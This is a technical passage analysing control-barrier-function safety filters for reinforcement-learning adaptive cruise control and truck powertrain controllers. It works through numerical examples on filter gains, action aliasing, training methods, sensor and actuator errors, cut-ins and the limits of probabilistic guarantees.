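Hailemichael and colleagues simulated a truck that weighs 5 to 10 tons and has a ten-speed automated gearbox. The network outputs wheel torque and gear change, but the filter checks only the torque because its model of the gap does not include the gear. In that model, the truck's acceleration depends on wheel torque, mass, air drag, rolling resistance and slope.

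The filter uses the exponential barrier for a fixed minimum gap z₀, here with one gain for each term:

a ≤ a_l + k_v(v_l − v_f) + k_g(D − z₀)

The gain k_g = 0.2 multiplies the spare gap, and the gain k_v = 5 multiplies the speed difference. The filter uses the truck's mass and the slope to convert this limit into a torque.

In training, the lead vehicle followed three standard driving cycles, FTP-75 for the city and HWFET and ArtMw130 for the highway. The team varied the starting gap and the truck's weight and added noise to the lead vehicle's speed so that the network could not just memorise a cycle. They tested the trained network on different cycles with a 9-ton truck that started 1,500 m behind the lead vehicle. The set speed was 15 m/s in the city and 25 m/s on the highway.

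A second network was trained without a filter for comparison. It lost 1 point whenever the truck came closer than z₀ and 10 points for a crash. The other reward terms total at most 1 point per step, so the crash penalty equals the reward for ten perfect steps. The third controller was a conventional PID system, which used a map of the engine's fuel consumption to choose the most economical gear. Neither network had this map.

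| | PID | Network with filter | Network with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway fuel economy | 8.6 mpg | 9.3 mpg | 9.31 mpg |
| Highway mean gap | 95 m | 74 m | 73 m |
| City fuel economy | 6.8 mpg | 7.35 mpg | 7.38 mpg |
| City mean gap | 42 m | 39 m | 38 m |

The filter cost almost no fuel. The filtered network tended to drive in higher gears than the PID system, and its advantage on the highway ranged from 7.6% with a 10-ton truck to 11.6% with a 6-ton one. The shorter gaps did not save fuel through slipstreaming, because the simulated air drag depends only on the truck's own speed. (The paper gives a drag coefficient of 0.08, roughly a tenth of what is normal for a truck. If this isn't a misprint, the highway fuel figures are too favourable for all three controllers.)

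With the filter, the truck never crashed in training or came closer than z₀. Hailemichael and colleagues report that without it, unsafe actions became rarer and the agent eventually learned to drive safely, but they do not say how many times it crashed first, so the study does not show how many collisions the filter prevented. It does provide good evidence that a filter need not increase fuel use.

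### What the truck's gains require

Suppose the spare gap D − z₀ is 50 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, as in the running example with a minimum gap of 10 m. The truck's constraint becomes

a ≤ a_l − 5 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = a_l − 40

The truck would have to brake 40 m/s² harder than the lead vehicle, about four times the acceleration of gravity. This figure comes from putting Hailemichael and colleagues' gains into their constraint, and they do not report it. The gap alone requires far less braking. *Optimal control barrier functions for RL based safe powertrain control* (Hailemichael, Ayalew and Ivanco, 2024), a follow-up with a similar truck, gives a maximum braking of 2.27 m/s² on a flat road. If the lead vehicle kept its speed, the truck would use 22 m of the gap to slow by 10 m/s at that rate, leaving 28 m.

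A filtered truck would not normally reach this state in steady traffic. Suppose the truck is closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle travelling at constant speed, and the network tries to hold the truck's speed. The filter first corrects the network when the spare gap is 250 m. From then on, the truck never has to brake harder than about 0.4 m/s², and it is closing at only 2 m/s by the time the spare gap is 50 m. The impossible demand would arise after a cut-in, or if the lead vehicle braked much harder than the truck could.

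*Safe Reinforcement Learning for an Energy-Efficient Driver Assistance System* (Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues, 2023) uses the same type of barrier with very different gains, 0.8 on the gap and 2 on the speed difference. The table compares the two sets of gains for a lead vehicle at constant speed.

| | Gains 0.2 and 5 | Gains 0.8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a with 50 m to spare, closing at 10 m/s | −40 m/s² | +20 m/s² |
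| Spare gap at first correction, closing at 10 m/s | 250 m | 25 m |
| Spare gap at first correction, closing at 15 m/s | 375 m | 37.5 m |

In the same state, one filter requires harder braking than a truck can produce, while the other permits any acceleration the truck can produce. A truck braking at 2.27 m/s² needs 50 m to slow by 15 m/s, so the filter with gains of 0.8 and 2 would intervene too late for the faster approach. The driver-assistance study reports no collisions in training, so either its truck had stronger brakes or such approaches did not occur.

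### The simulation behind the safety claim

Exponential barriers assume unlimited braking, so Hailemichael and colleagues add a check for the real limits. The check simulates a worst case in which a fully loaded truck travels downhill at top speed while the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can. At each time step, the program calculates the relative deceleration that the constraint requires, caps it at what the brakes can deliver, and updates the gap and closing speed. If the spare gap is still positive at the end, the team accepts the barrier gains. Otherwise, they choose new ones and repeat the simulation.

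When the brakes cannot meet the constraint, the barrier theorem no longer applies, and the claim to safety rests entirely on this check. A simulation covers only its own starting state and any others shown to be less dangerous. A truck that first detects a slower vehicle near the edge of its 350 m sensor range has far more room than one whose lane another vehicle enters 50 m ahead. Suppose the truck is travelling at 30 m/s and the other vehicle at 20 m/s, with 50 m between them beyond the minimum gap. If the other vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² and the truck at 2.27 m/s², the truck crosses the minimum gap after 5.4 s, still closing at about 8.5 m/s. The check must either include such cut-ins or rule them out.

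It also needs a realistic limit on the lead vehicle's braking. The 2024 study assumes a limit of 2 m/s². Suppose a truck is following a car at the mean highway gap of 74 m, with both travelling at 25 m/s. If the car makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², it stops in 39 m. The truck then has 113 m to stop, but it needs 138 m even if it immediately brakes at its full 2.27 m/s², so it hits the car at almost 11 m/s.

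The 2024 study replaced the exponential barrier with one based on stopping distances, which distinguishes states that the old filter treated the same. With gains of 0.2 and 5 and 50 m to spare, the old filter requires 40 m/s² of braking both for a truck at 15 m/s behind a vehicle at 5 m/s and for a truck at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 20 m/s. The slower truck can stop in time whatever the other vehicle does, because it needs just under 50 m. The faster one needs 98 m if both vehicles may brake fully. Hailemichael and colleagues report that the truck never came closer than 2 m during training with the new barrier. It also earned more reward than with an exponential barrier, because the new filter allowed faster approaches.

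### Five cars and two learning algorithms

Cheng and colleagues compared learning with and without a filter in a line of five cars. The agent sets the fourth car's acceleration and is trained to save fuel in congested traffic. It receives every car's position, speed and acceleration. Its filter enforces a minimum gap of 2 m as a hard constraint, while the reward discourages gaps of 3 m or less, both in front of the car and behind it.

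The filter's initial model of the car omitted a resistance proportional to speed, which slows the simulated car by 2 m/s² at 20 m/s. Its models of the neighbouring drivers were also inaccurate. A statistical method called a Gaussian process used about 1,000 recent measurements to estimate the missing part of the motion and the uncertainty of that estimate. The filter left a margin for that uncertainty.

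Cheng and colleagues used two existing learning algorithms. TRPO limits how far each update can change the policy, while DDPG trains an actor and a critic on stored experience. In the experiments, neither algorithm violated the 2 m gap with the filter, but almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. TRPO learned faster with the filter and usually reached a higher reward, although it sometimes found an equally good policy without it. DDPG also did better with the filter, but it did not learn to drive well in either case. The DDPG result is more interesting for safety, because the filtered car kept its distance even though its network had learned little.

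The unfiltered agents may have had an unusually unhelpful reward. The penalty for a short gap is 500 divided by the absolute gap in metres. It is 167 at 3 m and 250 at 2 m, which should be a strong deterrent. But the simulation continues after a collision, so the gap can become negative as one car passes through another. At an overlap of 50 m, the penalty is only 10. DDPG's gaps were far below zero throughout training, so it had little incentive to return to a positive gap. A better penalty, or ending each episode at the first collision, might have reduced the difference between the filtered and unfiltered agents.

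### Carrying corrections into the next policy

Cheng and colleagues describe two ways to combine the network and the filter. In the simpler version, the filter corrects each command, but the learning algorithm updates the network around its uncorrected policy. They object that this policy never controlled the car. If the network keeps producing commands that would hit an obstacle and the filter keeps steering the car around it, the next update should start from the safe manoeuvre.

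Their second version therefore adds all earlier corrections to the network's output. At update k, the command is

a = network output + sum of corrections from updates 0 to k − 1 + new correction

The first two terms form the new proposal, and the filter calculates the last one. In the earlier headway barrier example, γ = 1 gives a limit of −2.2 m/s². If the network outputs +1 m/s², the filter's correction is −3.2 m/s². At the next update, the program adds that −3.2 m/s² to the network's output, so the proposal starts at −2.2 m/s² even if the network has not changed.

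The mean of the agent's proposed accelerations affects which actions it can explore. Suppose random exploration spreads the proposals around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². With a mean of +1 m/s², only about 0.07% of proposals are below −2.2 m/s² and reach the car unchanged, so the agent can hardly ever test whether braking harder than the minimum would increase its reward. It can test this far more often with a mean of −2.2 m/s², because half of the proposals then reach the car unchanged.

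Calculating the sum exactly would mean keeping every earlier network and solving every earlier quadratic program again at each step. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second neural network to approximate the sum. Errors in the approximation do not affect safety, because the current filter still checks the total. Their other theorem limits how much performance an update can lose when the algorithm is TRPO, but that limit may not hold with the approximation.

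In another experiment, the task was to balance a pendulum. Under the first policy, the pendulum stayed upright only because the filter held it at the edge of the safe region. By the last update, the filter added no new correction in the trial shown. The original network had not necessarily become safe on its own, because the proposed action also included the second network's accumulated corrections.

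### When different proposals have the same result

In the running example, the filter makes the car brake at 2.2 m/s² whether the agent proposes +2, 0 or −2 m/s². The gap, speeds and reward at the next step are the same in all three cases. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The agent can't tell from the outcome that −2 was almost right and +2 was badly wrong.

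The filter affects training through the critic. An accurate critic gives every proposal above −2.2 m/s² the same value, so an actor that proposes +1 m/s² has no gradient to follow, even if braking at 3 m/s² would be best.

Despite aliasing, the agent can still learn that being close to a slower vehicle is bad, because states in which the filter brakes sharply tend to bring low rewards. It can then slow down earlier, before the filter changes its commands. Hailemichael and colleagues explain the behaviour of their driver-assistance agent this way. Its reward had no term for corrections, yet after training the filter made only small, infrequent corrections, all during fast approaches at short range.

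That comparison cannot show how much of the improvement was due to learning, because both the agent and the driver changed. The large corrections came from an agent trained for a few episodes, paired with a simulated distracted driver who ignored the closing speed until the gap was below 50 m. The small corrections came from a well-trained agent paired with a more careful driver.

### Which command should the agent learn from?

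The simplest approach is to store the proposed command and treat the filter as part of the environment. The learning algorithm needs no changes, and any theory about it still applies. The drawback is that the critic is flat where the filter replaces different proposals with the same command, so the actor has no slope to follow there. A real critic is never perfectly accurate, though, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that its errors can leave enough slope for the actor to keep improving. Random exploration also helps when the actor is close to the limit.

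Storing the executed command instead gives the critic accurate data about what the car did. But those data contain no commands above the limit, so the critic's estimates for such commands are unreliable. If the critic then rates the unfiltered proposal of +1 m/s² during training, its estimate may be far too high and shift the actor in the wrong direction. The program can avoid this by passing the proposal through the filter before the critic rates it.

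Algorithms that learn from the probability of each command have a further problem. With a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1, the network's policy is a smooth bell curve, but more than 99.9% of the executed commands are exactly −2.2 m/s², so the probability density at that value is no longer finite. Markgraf and colleagues use a solution from earlier work, which combines the advantage of the executed command (how much better it is than average) with the probability of the proposed one, so a program that uses it has to keep both.

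A third approach penalises corrections by subtracting the squared correction, multiplied by a weight w, from the reward. In the example, the penalty is 10.2w for a proposal of +1, 4.8w for 0 and less than 0.1w for −2. The critic's estimates now rise as the proposal gets closer to the safe range. Because these estimates include future penalties, the actor also learns to avoid situations that will require corrections later.

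However, the penalty changes the agent's goal. Suppose the best policy is to follow at exactly the limit. Random exploration around that command would incur a penalty about half the time, so the agent has a reason to keep more distance than necessary. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, large values of w made performance significantly worse on a balancing task. No choice of w can weaken the filter's guarantee.

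### Differentiating through the quadratic program

The fourth approach makes the filter the last layer of the network. Differentiable optimisation software calculates how the quadratic program's solution changes with the proposed action, and training uses this sensitivity to adjust the network's weights. This seems to be the most direct way to include the filter's effect in training.

When the agent controls only acceleration and its proposal is below the limit, a small change in the proposal changes the command by the same amount, so the derivative is 1. Above the limit, the command stays fixed and the derivative is 0, so the actor gets no learning signal from the reward at any step in which the filter intervenes. If the agent could also steer, it would lose only the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, and it could still learn to move along that boundary.

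There are two remedies. One adds the squared correction directly to the actor's loss. This moves an unsafe proposal only as far as the limit, because safe actions need no correction. Markgraf and colleagues introduce the other, which trains a second critic to predict the discounted sum of future corrections. The actor can then learn to stay inside the safe set when that avoids later corrections.

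| Method | Signal when the filter intervenes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Store the proposal | none, if the critic is accurate | learning may stall at unsafe proposals |
| Store the executed command | reliable value for that command only | critic has no data on unsafe proposals |
| Penalise corrections in the reward | slope towards the safe range | changes the agent's goal |
| Differentiate through the program | none, with one command and one limit | needs an extra training term and more computing |

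Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. For some algorithms, such as A2C, training is also identical. A2C draws its actions from a probability distribution and has a critic that rates only states. Because this critic doesn't take actions as input, it doesn't matter whether the action was recorded before or after the filter.

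TD3, which outputs a single action for each state, behaves differently. The team tested it on a pendulum, a quadrotor drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs for each method. Without any remedy, the two approaches did about equally well on the pendulum, but differentiating through the filter was clearly worse on the other three tasks, and several runs failed to converge. With the better of the two remedies, differentiating through the filter matched or beat the reward penalty on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time as leaving the filter in the environment.

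None of these tasks involved a car. When a cruise controller has only one acceleration command and the filter overrides it, no gradient passes back through the filter, so differentiating through it has little advantage over a penalty. Penalising corrections in the reward is probably the better first choice for ACC. It requires no special software, and the designer can check whether the penalty weight is too high by comparing the following distance with and without the penalty.

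### Training with a barrier and driving without one

If a network learns to satisfy the barrier constraint, a designer might want to remove the filter after training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train robots with a filter and a barrier term in the reward, then run the finished policy without the filter. They argue that humanoid robots have too little computing power and too much sensor noise for a filter to work well while the robot is moving.

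Their barrier reward has two parts. The first is the amount by which the proposal breaks the constraint, as a negative number. The second compares the proposal with the filtered command:

exp(−(correction)²/σ²) − 1

The second part is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections. For the running example, take σ = 0.5 m/s², the paper's value for its simplest robot. A proposal of +1 m/s² then scores −5.8 on the first part and a proposal of 0 scores −4, but both score almost −1 on the second. The second part is therefore as flat as an aliased critic for seriously unsafe proposals, and the agent can learn which of the two is worse only from the first part.

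They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts in which a simulated point robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which each policy succeeded.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
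| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with only a filter did worse than the agent trained with no protection. Aliasing is a plausible explanation. In training, proposing to drive straight into an obstacle had the same result as proposing to pass just beside it. Because the filter always prevented collisions, the agent never received the collision penalty and had no reason to learn to avoid obstacles itself.

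Most of the improvement in the unfiltered policy came from the barrier reward. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which is too small to mean much over 1,000 layouts. When the team added random disturbances to the robot's motion in training, the difference grew to about four points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter more clearly helped the agent learn quickly and avoid safety violations during training.

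The small network that Kuutti and colleagues trained with safety cages did avoid collisions without them, but it had been penalized during training for breaking the cages' rules, which discouraged it from relying on them. Yang and colleagues trained their agent with a filter alone, without a penalty to discourage reliance on the filter.

They also tried the combined method on a real humanoid robot, a Unitree G1. Without a filter, the robot walked around obstacles even when its commands led straight into them, and it climbed stairs with 30 cm risers that a policy trained without the barrier method could not climb. This is good evidence that the training carries over to hardware, but it comes from a limited set of demonstrations.

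### Why the guarantee disappears with the filter

Without the filter, the invariance proof would hold only if the network itself obeyed the barrier limit in every state of the safe set, and a high reward in training does not show that it does. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, even the best policy failed in 7.3% of layouts with its filter off and 1.0% with it on.

The paper includes a theorem showing that a filter designed for continuous time still works approximately in a simulation with short time steps, with an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. This justifies using the simple filter formula in training. The theorem assumes a controller that satisfies the barrier condition everywhere, so it does not apply to a network that has only learned to imitate the filter.

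The reasons for removing a filter from a humanoid robot are much weaker for ACC. The headway filter takes only a few arithmetic operations, so removing it saves almost no computing time. Sensor noise can cause unnecessary braking, but a designer can address this by improving the measurements or adjusting the margins, without giving up the constraint.

A low correction rate is not a good reason either. If a trained network needs a correction in only one of every 10,000 steps, and each step lasts 0.1 s, the car still needs a correction about every 17 minutes on average. Some of those corrections will be tiny, but others may occur in the rare situations that the network did not learn to handle.

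## Which assumptions about the road, the sensors and the vehicle does the guarantee rest on?

A filter that stays switched on protects the headway only while the car and the traffic match its model. The proof assumes that the gap and both speeds are measured exactly, and that the car carries out commands immediately and in full. It also assumes that the car starts in the safe set, behind a vehicle its sensors have detected. Real driving violates all of these assumptions to some extent. Extra distance can compensate for many of the errors, but not for a vehicle that the sensors miss.

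### Delay and sampling

In the running example, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a vehicle at 20 m/s, and h is 6 m for a headway of 1.8 s. If the network's proposal of +1 m/s² reaches the wheels, h falls at 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 m/s. If the filter corrects the proposal immediately but the brakes respond 0.5 s later, h falls by 5.9 m at that rate. The closing speed also grows during the delay, so h falls slightly further and the car leaves the safe set by a few centimetres, even though the filter calculated its limit correctly. With the 0.2 s delay of Lin and colleagues' simulated Prius, h would fall by 2.4 m.

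The usual solution is for the controller to predict the speed and gap at the moment a new command will take effect, and to apply the barrier limit to that future state. It calculates the prediction from a stored list of commands that it has sent but the car has not yet carried out. If the stored commands are all +1 m/s², the predicted speed is 30.5 m/s, the predicted gap is 54.9 m and h is about zero. The limit is then −5.8 m/s², while a filter without prediction would require only −2.2 m/s² with γ = 1 per second. A filter that had used prediction from the start would have blocked the +1 m/s² commands, because it would have calculated the −2.2 m/s² limit half a second earlier.

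The controller can predict the ego vehicle's motion because it has a record of its own commands, but it has no such record for the lead vehicle. If the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² during the half-second delay, it loses 4 m/s and the gap shrinks by an extra metre. To allow for this, the filter has to lower its limit by a further (4 + 1)/1.8 = 2.8 m/s², whether or not the lead vehicle is braking. Shortening the delay is therefore more useful than predicting across it.

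Sampling causes a similar but smaller problem. A computer that updates every 0.1 s holds its command fixed between updates while the traffic changes. If the lead vehicle starts braking just after a measurement, the constraint can fail until the next one. A sampled-data margin lowers the limit so that the constraint still holds at the end of the step in the worst case. In the running example, with γ = 1 and a lead vehicle that may brake at 8 m/s², the margin lowers the limit from −2.2 to −2.8 m/s², or to about −2.35 m/s² with updates every 0.02 s.

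The discrete-time version of the constraint accounts for the step length, but it constrains h only at the sampling instants. If both accelerations are constant during a step of length Δt, h follows a parabola, which can dip below the straight line between two samples by at most kΔt²/8, where k is how much harder the ego vehicle brakes than the lead vehicle. Even with k = 10 m/s² and steps of 0.1 s, the dip is only 1.3 cm.

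### Errors in the measured gap and speed

The headway limit is (v_l − v_f + γh)/τ, so measurement errors directly change the permitted acceleration. With τ = 1.8 s and γ = 0.5 per second, an error of 1 m/s in the relative speed shifts the limit by 1/1.8 = 0.56 m/s². An error of 2 m in the gap shifts it by the same amount, because γ halves the gap error.

If both errors persist and make the situation look safer than it is, the filter permits 1.1 m/s² too much acceleration, and the true h satisfies only dh/dt ≥ −γh − 2 m/s. It can therefore fall to −2/0.5 = −4 m. At 30 m/s, the car may come within 50 m of the vehicle ahead instead of 54 m, which is still a headway of about 1.7 s. Below 2.2 m/s, the required gap is less than 4 m, and the weakened guarantee no longer rules out a collision.

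A robust margin, sized for the worst error within stated bounds, restores the original guarantee. In the running example, it lowers the acceleration limit from −3.9 to −5.0 m/s², and in steady traffic the car follows 4 m further back than the minimum. Raising γ to 1 cuts this extra distance to 3 m by reducing the effect of speed errors, but a 2 m error in the gap then shifts the permitted acceleration by 1.1 m/s² instead of 0.56.

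Random measurement errors can make the ride less comfortable. If the speed measurement jumps by 1 m/s between updates while the filter is active, the commanded acceleration jumps by 0.56 m/s², which passengers feel as jerk. Averaging the last half second of measurements smooths the command but delays the information by about a quarter of a second on average. Averaging does not remove a constant bias, so a radar that always overestimates the gap by 2 m needs recalibration or a margin of at least 2 m.

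### Mass, slope, grip and slow brakes

The filter calculates an acceleration, but the car's computer controls wheel torque or brake pressure. A second model converts the acceleration into torque or pressure, and its errors also weaken the guarantee. Ames and colleagues' 1,650 kg car needs a braking force of about 3,300 N at the wheels to slow at 2.2 m/s² from 30 m/s. With 400 kg of passengers and luggage, the same force slows it at only 1.8 m/s². A 5% downhill slope reduces the deceleration by another 0.5 m/s².

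If the actual acceleration can exceed the command by up to M, h can fall to −τM/γ. For the loaded car on the slope, M is about 0.9 m/s². With γ = 1, the car may then come 1.7 m closer to the one ahead than the rule permits. The controller can estimate the mass and slope while driving and correct the force. It can also subtract M from every acceleration limit, which restores the guarantee if the brakes can deliver the extra force.

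Poor tyre grip needs a different correction because it reduces the maximum braking available. A car that can brake at only 1 m/s² on ice needs 450 m to stop from 30 m/s, and a stronger brake command will not shorten that distance. The filter has to switch to a lower braking limit b before the car needs to brake hard. This is difficult because the maximum grip becomes measurable only when the tyres are close to it, which does not happen in gentle driving.

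When the brakes lag, the acceleration moves gradually towards the command, so a new command no longer changes dh/dt immediately. The headway barrier then has a relative degree of two, like the fixed-gap barrier, and the simple proof no longer applies. If the command changes from +1 to −2.2 m/s² and the lag has a time constant of 0.5 s, the car ends up about 1.6 m/s faster than the model predicts, which makes h about 2.9 m lower than predicted. A designer can add the actual acceleration to the model and use a high-order barrier, or treat the difference between commanded and actual acceleration as a disturbance.

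### A truck that braked later than commanded

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested the second approach on a full-size heavy truck without a trailer. They describe their tests as the first experiments with control barrier functions on an automotive system. The truck received the lead vehicle's position, speed and acceleration by radio. A hand-designed controller, not a learned one, proposed the acceleration. The barrier required a gap that depended on both vehicles' speeds, such as 2 m when both were stationary and 21.5 m when both were travelling at 16 m/s.

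In simulation, the filter kept h above zero while the lead vehicle braked hard to a stop, but on the real truck h fell below zero every time in the same manoeuvre. The truck responded late, and its acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². To make the runs comparable, the team replayed one recording of a braking lead vehicle to the controller and calculated h from the recorded motion, so a negative h does not mean the truck hit anything.

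Alan and colleagues assumed a maximum mismatch M of 4.5 m/s². Subtracting this from every limit would be very wasteful with their slow rate of γ = 0.1 per second. At 16 m/s, the truck would have to follow about 71 m further back than the barrier otherwise requires. They instead used input-to-state safety, which accepts that a disturbance may push the car out of the safe set and limits how far. For the headway barrier, the method changes the limit to

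a ≤ (v_l − v_f + γh)/τ − τ/c

where c is a positive number chosen by the designer. A smaller c means more braking. With the mismatch included, the barrier's derivative satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh + τ²/c − τM

The last two terms together are never below −cM²/4, because adding cM²/4 to them gives a perfect square, (τ/√c − M√c/2)². It follows that a car starting in the safe set keeps

h ≥ −cM²/(4γ)

With no mismatch, this is the original guarantee. With a constant c, the team had to choose between a useless bound and a very long following distance. They therefore let c grow with h, as c₀e^(λh), so that the truck brakes much more cautiously near the boundary than far from it. They tested nine settings with three runs each, and the table shows five. The last column gives the increase over the intended following distance of 25 m at 16 m/s.

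| c₀ | λ | Guaranteed minimum of h | Lowest h measured | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

Five of the nine settings kept h above zero throughout. The truck behaved almost identically with the second and third settings in the table, although one guarantee is about 29 times weaker than the other. The setting in the last row has the strongest guarantee of the nine but the worst measured result. The theorem covers any mismatch up to 4.5 m/s², including one that lasts for the whole manoeuvre, so the setting with the strongest guarantee need not perform best in one particular stop.

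Even the tighter guarantees permit a collision, because the required gap is 2 m when both vehicles have stopped, and a shortfall of 4.4 m would mean contact. The theorem also doesn't limit how hard the truck can brake.

Following distance explains the test results at least as well as the barrier does. Every setting that added 4.3 m or more of following distance kept h above zero, and every setting that added 3.5 m or less did not. An ordinary filter with a following distance about 5 m longer might also have passed, but the team did not test one. The experiment is strong evidence that an unmodelled delay can cause a barrier that works in simulation to fail, but weaker evidence that this repair is better than a longer following distance.

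The guarantee also depends on the network, through the mismatch bound M. If a network's commands range from −3 to +2 m/s² and the brakes respond late, a jump from one extreme to the other produces a temporary mismatch of 5 m/s². Smoother commands would produce a smaller mismatch. Engineers who measure M with one network should therefore measure it again after retraining, or assume the largest jump the command range allows.

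### Adapting the model while driving

A robust margin stays in place even when the actual error is small. Adaptive methods try to reduce this margin by estimating the unknown quantities while the car is driving. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated cruise controller with three unknown constants for rolling resistance and air drag.

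The filter calculates its limit as if the current estimates were correct. An update rule adjusts these estimates using the difference between measured and predicted acceleration, progress towards the set speed, and the barrier. The barrier's influence is proportional to 1/(h(1 + h)), so it is 56 times stronger at h = 0.5 m than at h = 6 m. Near the boundary, it quickly moves the estimates in the cautious direction, towards less drag and therefore more braking. The proof adds a logarithmic barrier term, the tracking error and the estimation error into one quantity. The car could reach the boundary only if that quantity became infinite, which Kamaldar shows cannot happen in a finite time.

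In the simulation, the car started at 25 m/s, 60 m behind a lead vehicle whose speed changed in steps between 10 and 18 m/s. The adaptive filter kept the 1.8 s headway, with h averaging 0.53 m and never falling below 0.17 m. With a robust filter, h averaged 6.27 m and never fell below 2.81 m. The headway constraint held even though the estimates never converged to the true values, because the nearly constant speeds provided too little information for convergence.

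The comparison favors the adaptive method because the robust filter is more cautious than it needs to be. The robust filter allows for any combination of constants up to a certain size, including negative drag that pushes the car forward. At 15 m/s, it guards against a forward push of 2.7 m/s², which accounts for most of its extra distance. A filter that assumed zero drag would also be safe, since real drag only helps the brakes, and it would settle about 1.3 m above the boundary at 15 m/s. The simulated drag is also very strong. At 25 m/s, it slows the car by 2 m/s², almost as much as the brakes, which the simulation limits to about 2.5 m/s².

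The theorem requires the unknown quantities to be constant and within known bounds, and the car to start inside the safe set. A hilly road violates the first condition. An unknown load also falls outside the method, because mass changes the effect of the wheel force, which the method assumes is known. Kamaldar proves that the guarantee holds under bounded errors in the measured acceleration, however large the bound. The proof does not cover errors in the measured gap, and the smallest margin of 0.17 m leaves little room for them.

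### What "with probability 1 − δ" covers

The Gaussian process in Cheng and colleagues' five-car study can estimate errors from data even when they don't fit a simple formula with a few unknown constants. Its estimates are precise near the measurements and uncertain far from them.

Let μ(x) be the predicted error in the car's acceleration in state x, and σ(x) its standard deviation. A typical theorem provides a multiplier β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

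|actual error − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

for every state x in a chosen region. The filter then assumes the worst error in that range. Suppose the model predicts that drag slows the car by 0.5 m/s², with σ = 0.1 m/s² and β = 3. The true figure lies between 0.2 and 0.8 m/s², so the filter may raise its acceleration limit by 0.2 m/s² but no more.

In this kind of theorem, δ is the probability that misleading measurements make the bound fail somewhere in the region. If the bound holds, it holds for the whole drive and for every later drive with the same model in the same conditions. With δ = 0.01, about one in a hundred data sets could produce a faulty model. If a carmaker installs one model in a million cars, the bound is either right in all of them or wrong in all of them, rather than wrong in 10,000.

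Other theorems give the probability for a single state or time step, which is a much weaker guarantee. An hour of driving has 36,000 steps of 0.1 s, so a bound that fails in 1% of steps fails about 360 times an hour on average. Most of these failures would be harmless because the car is usually far from the boundary, but a bound that holds in 99% of steps does not show that the drive is 99% safe.

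Both kinds of theorem also depend on assumptions that δ does not account for. The designer chooses how smooth the unknown error can be and how noisy the measurements are, and the bound may be wrong if either choice is wrong. The error must stay the same after data collection. If a model learns from a dry road and it starts to rain, the error changes, but the standard deviation stays small because the car's speed still resembles the data. δ also covers only the learned part of the model, so it is not the probability of a collision, which also depends on how other drivers behave.

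### Harder braking and cut-ins

In the running example, the stopping-distance barrier requires a gap of 65 m if the ego vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² and the lead vehicle at 8 m/s². If the lead vehicle actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops 5 m sooner, and an ego vehicle following at 65 m hits it at about 7 m/s. If the lead vehicle crashes into something and stops almost at once, the impact speed is about 16 m/s. A designer can cover that case by ignoring the lead vehicle's stopping distance, but the required gap grows to 90 m.

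Cut-ins violate a different assumption of the proof, which is that the gap changes continuously from a safe start. When a vehicle moves in from the next lane, it becomes the new lead vehicle and the gap jumps to a smaller value, which can make the barrier function h negative. The car is then outside the safe set even though every earlier command satisfied the constraint, and no command can bring it back immediately.

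When the car is outside the safe set, the constraint still makes the shortfall shrink if the brakes can deliver the required deceleration, but it does not keep the gap positive. Suppose a vehicle at 20 m/s cuts in 2 m ahead of an ego vehicle at 30 m/s, so h is −52 m. With γ = 0.5, the filter requires braking at 20 m/s². Even if the car could brake that hard, it would hit the other vehicle after about a quarter of a second, still closing at 5 m/s, even though the constraint would hold and h would rise until the impact.

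With real brakes, whether the vehicles collide depends on the distance the ego vehicle needs to match speeds. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to remove a closing speed of 10 m/s. It can therefore avoid a vehicle that cuts in 15 m ahead and keeps its speed, even though h is −39 m. If that vehicle cuts in 8 m ahead instead, the ego vehicle hits it at about 4.5 m/s. The barrier value alone does not separate these cases well, because it measures the shortfall in headway and not whether the ego vehicle can slow down in time.

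A practical design therefore uses two constraints. One keeps a comfortable headway and lets the car recover gently after a mild cut-in, for example when the new vehicle is faster and the gap is growing. The other, based on braking distance, triggers full braking when anything less could lead to a collision. The controller can also react before the cut-in by treating a vehicle that drifts towards the lane line as a lead vehicle. This gains time, but it makes the car brake for drivers who then stay in their lane. If a cut-in leaves less than the braking distance, ACC can only brake as hard as possible, because it cannot steer away.

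### Vehicles that never enter the calculation

All the margins above adjust a measured gap, so if the sensors do not detect a vehicle, the filter has no constraint for it. The network's command to accelerate then passes through unchanged, as it would on an empty road. In the truck tests by Alan and colleagues, the controller received the lead vehicle's data directly, and in Kamaldar's simulation it had the exact values, so neither study tested detection.

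The software must also decide which detected objects matter, because radar reflects off signs, bridges and barriers as well as stopped cars. Suppose it mistakes a bridge 100 m ahead for a stationary car while the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s. The headway filter with γ = 0.5 then requires braking at 3.9 m/s² on a clear road, with traffic behind. Designers avoid such false alarms by making the software ignore doubtful objects, but some of those objects are real vehicles.

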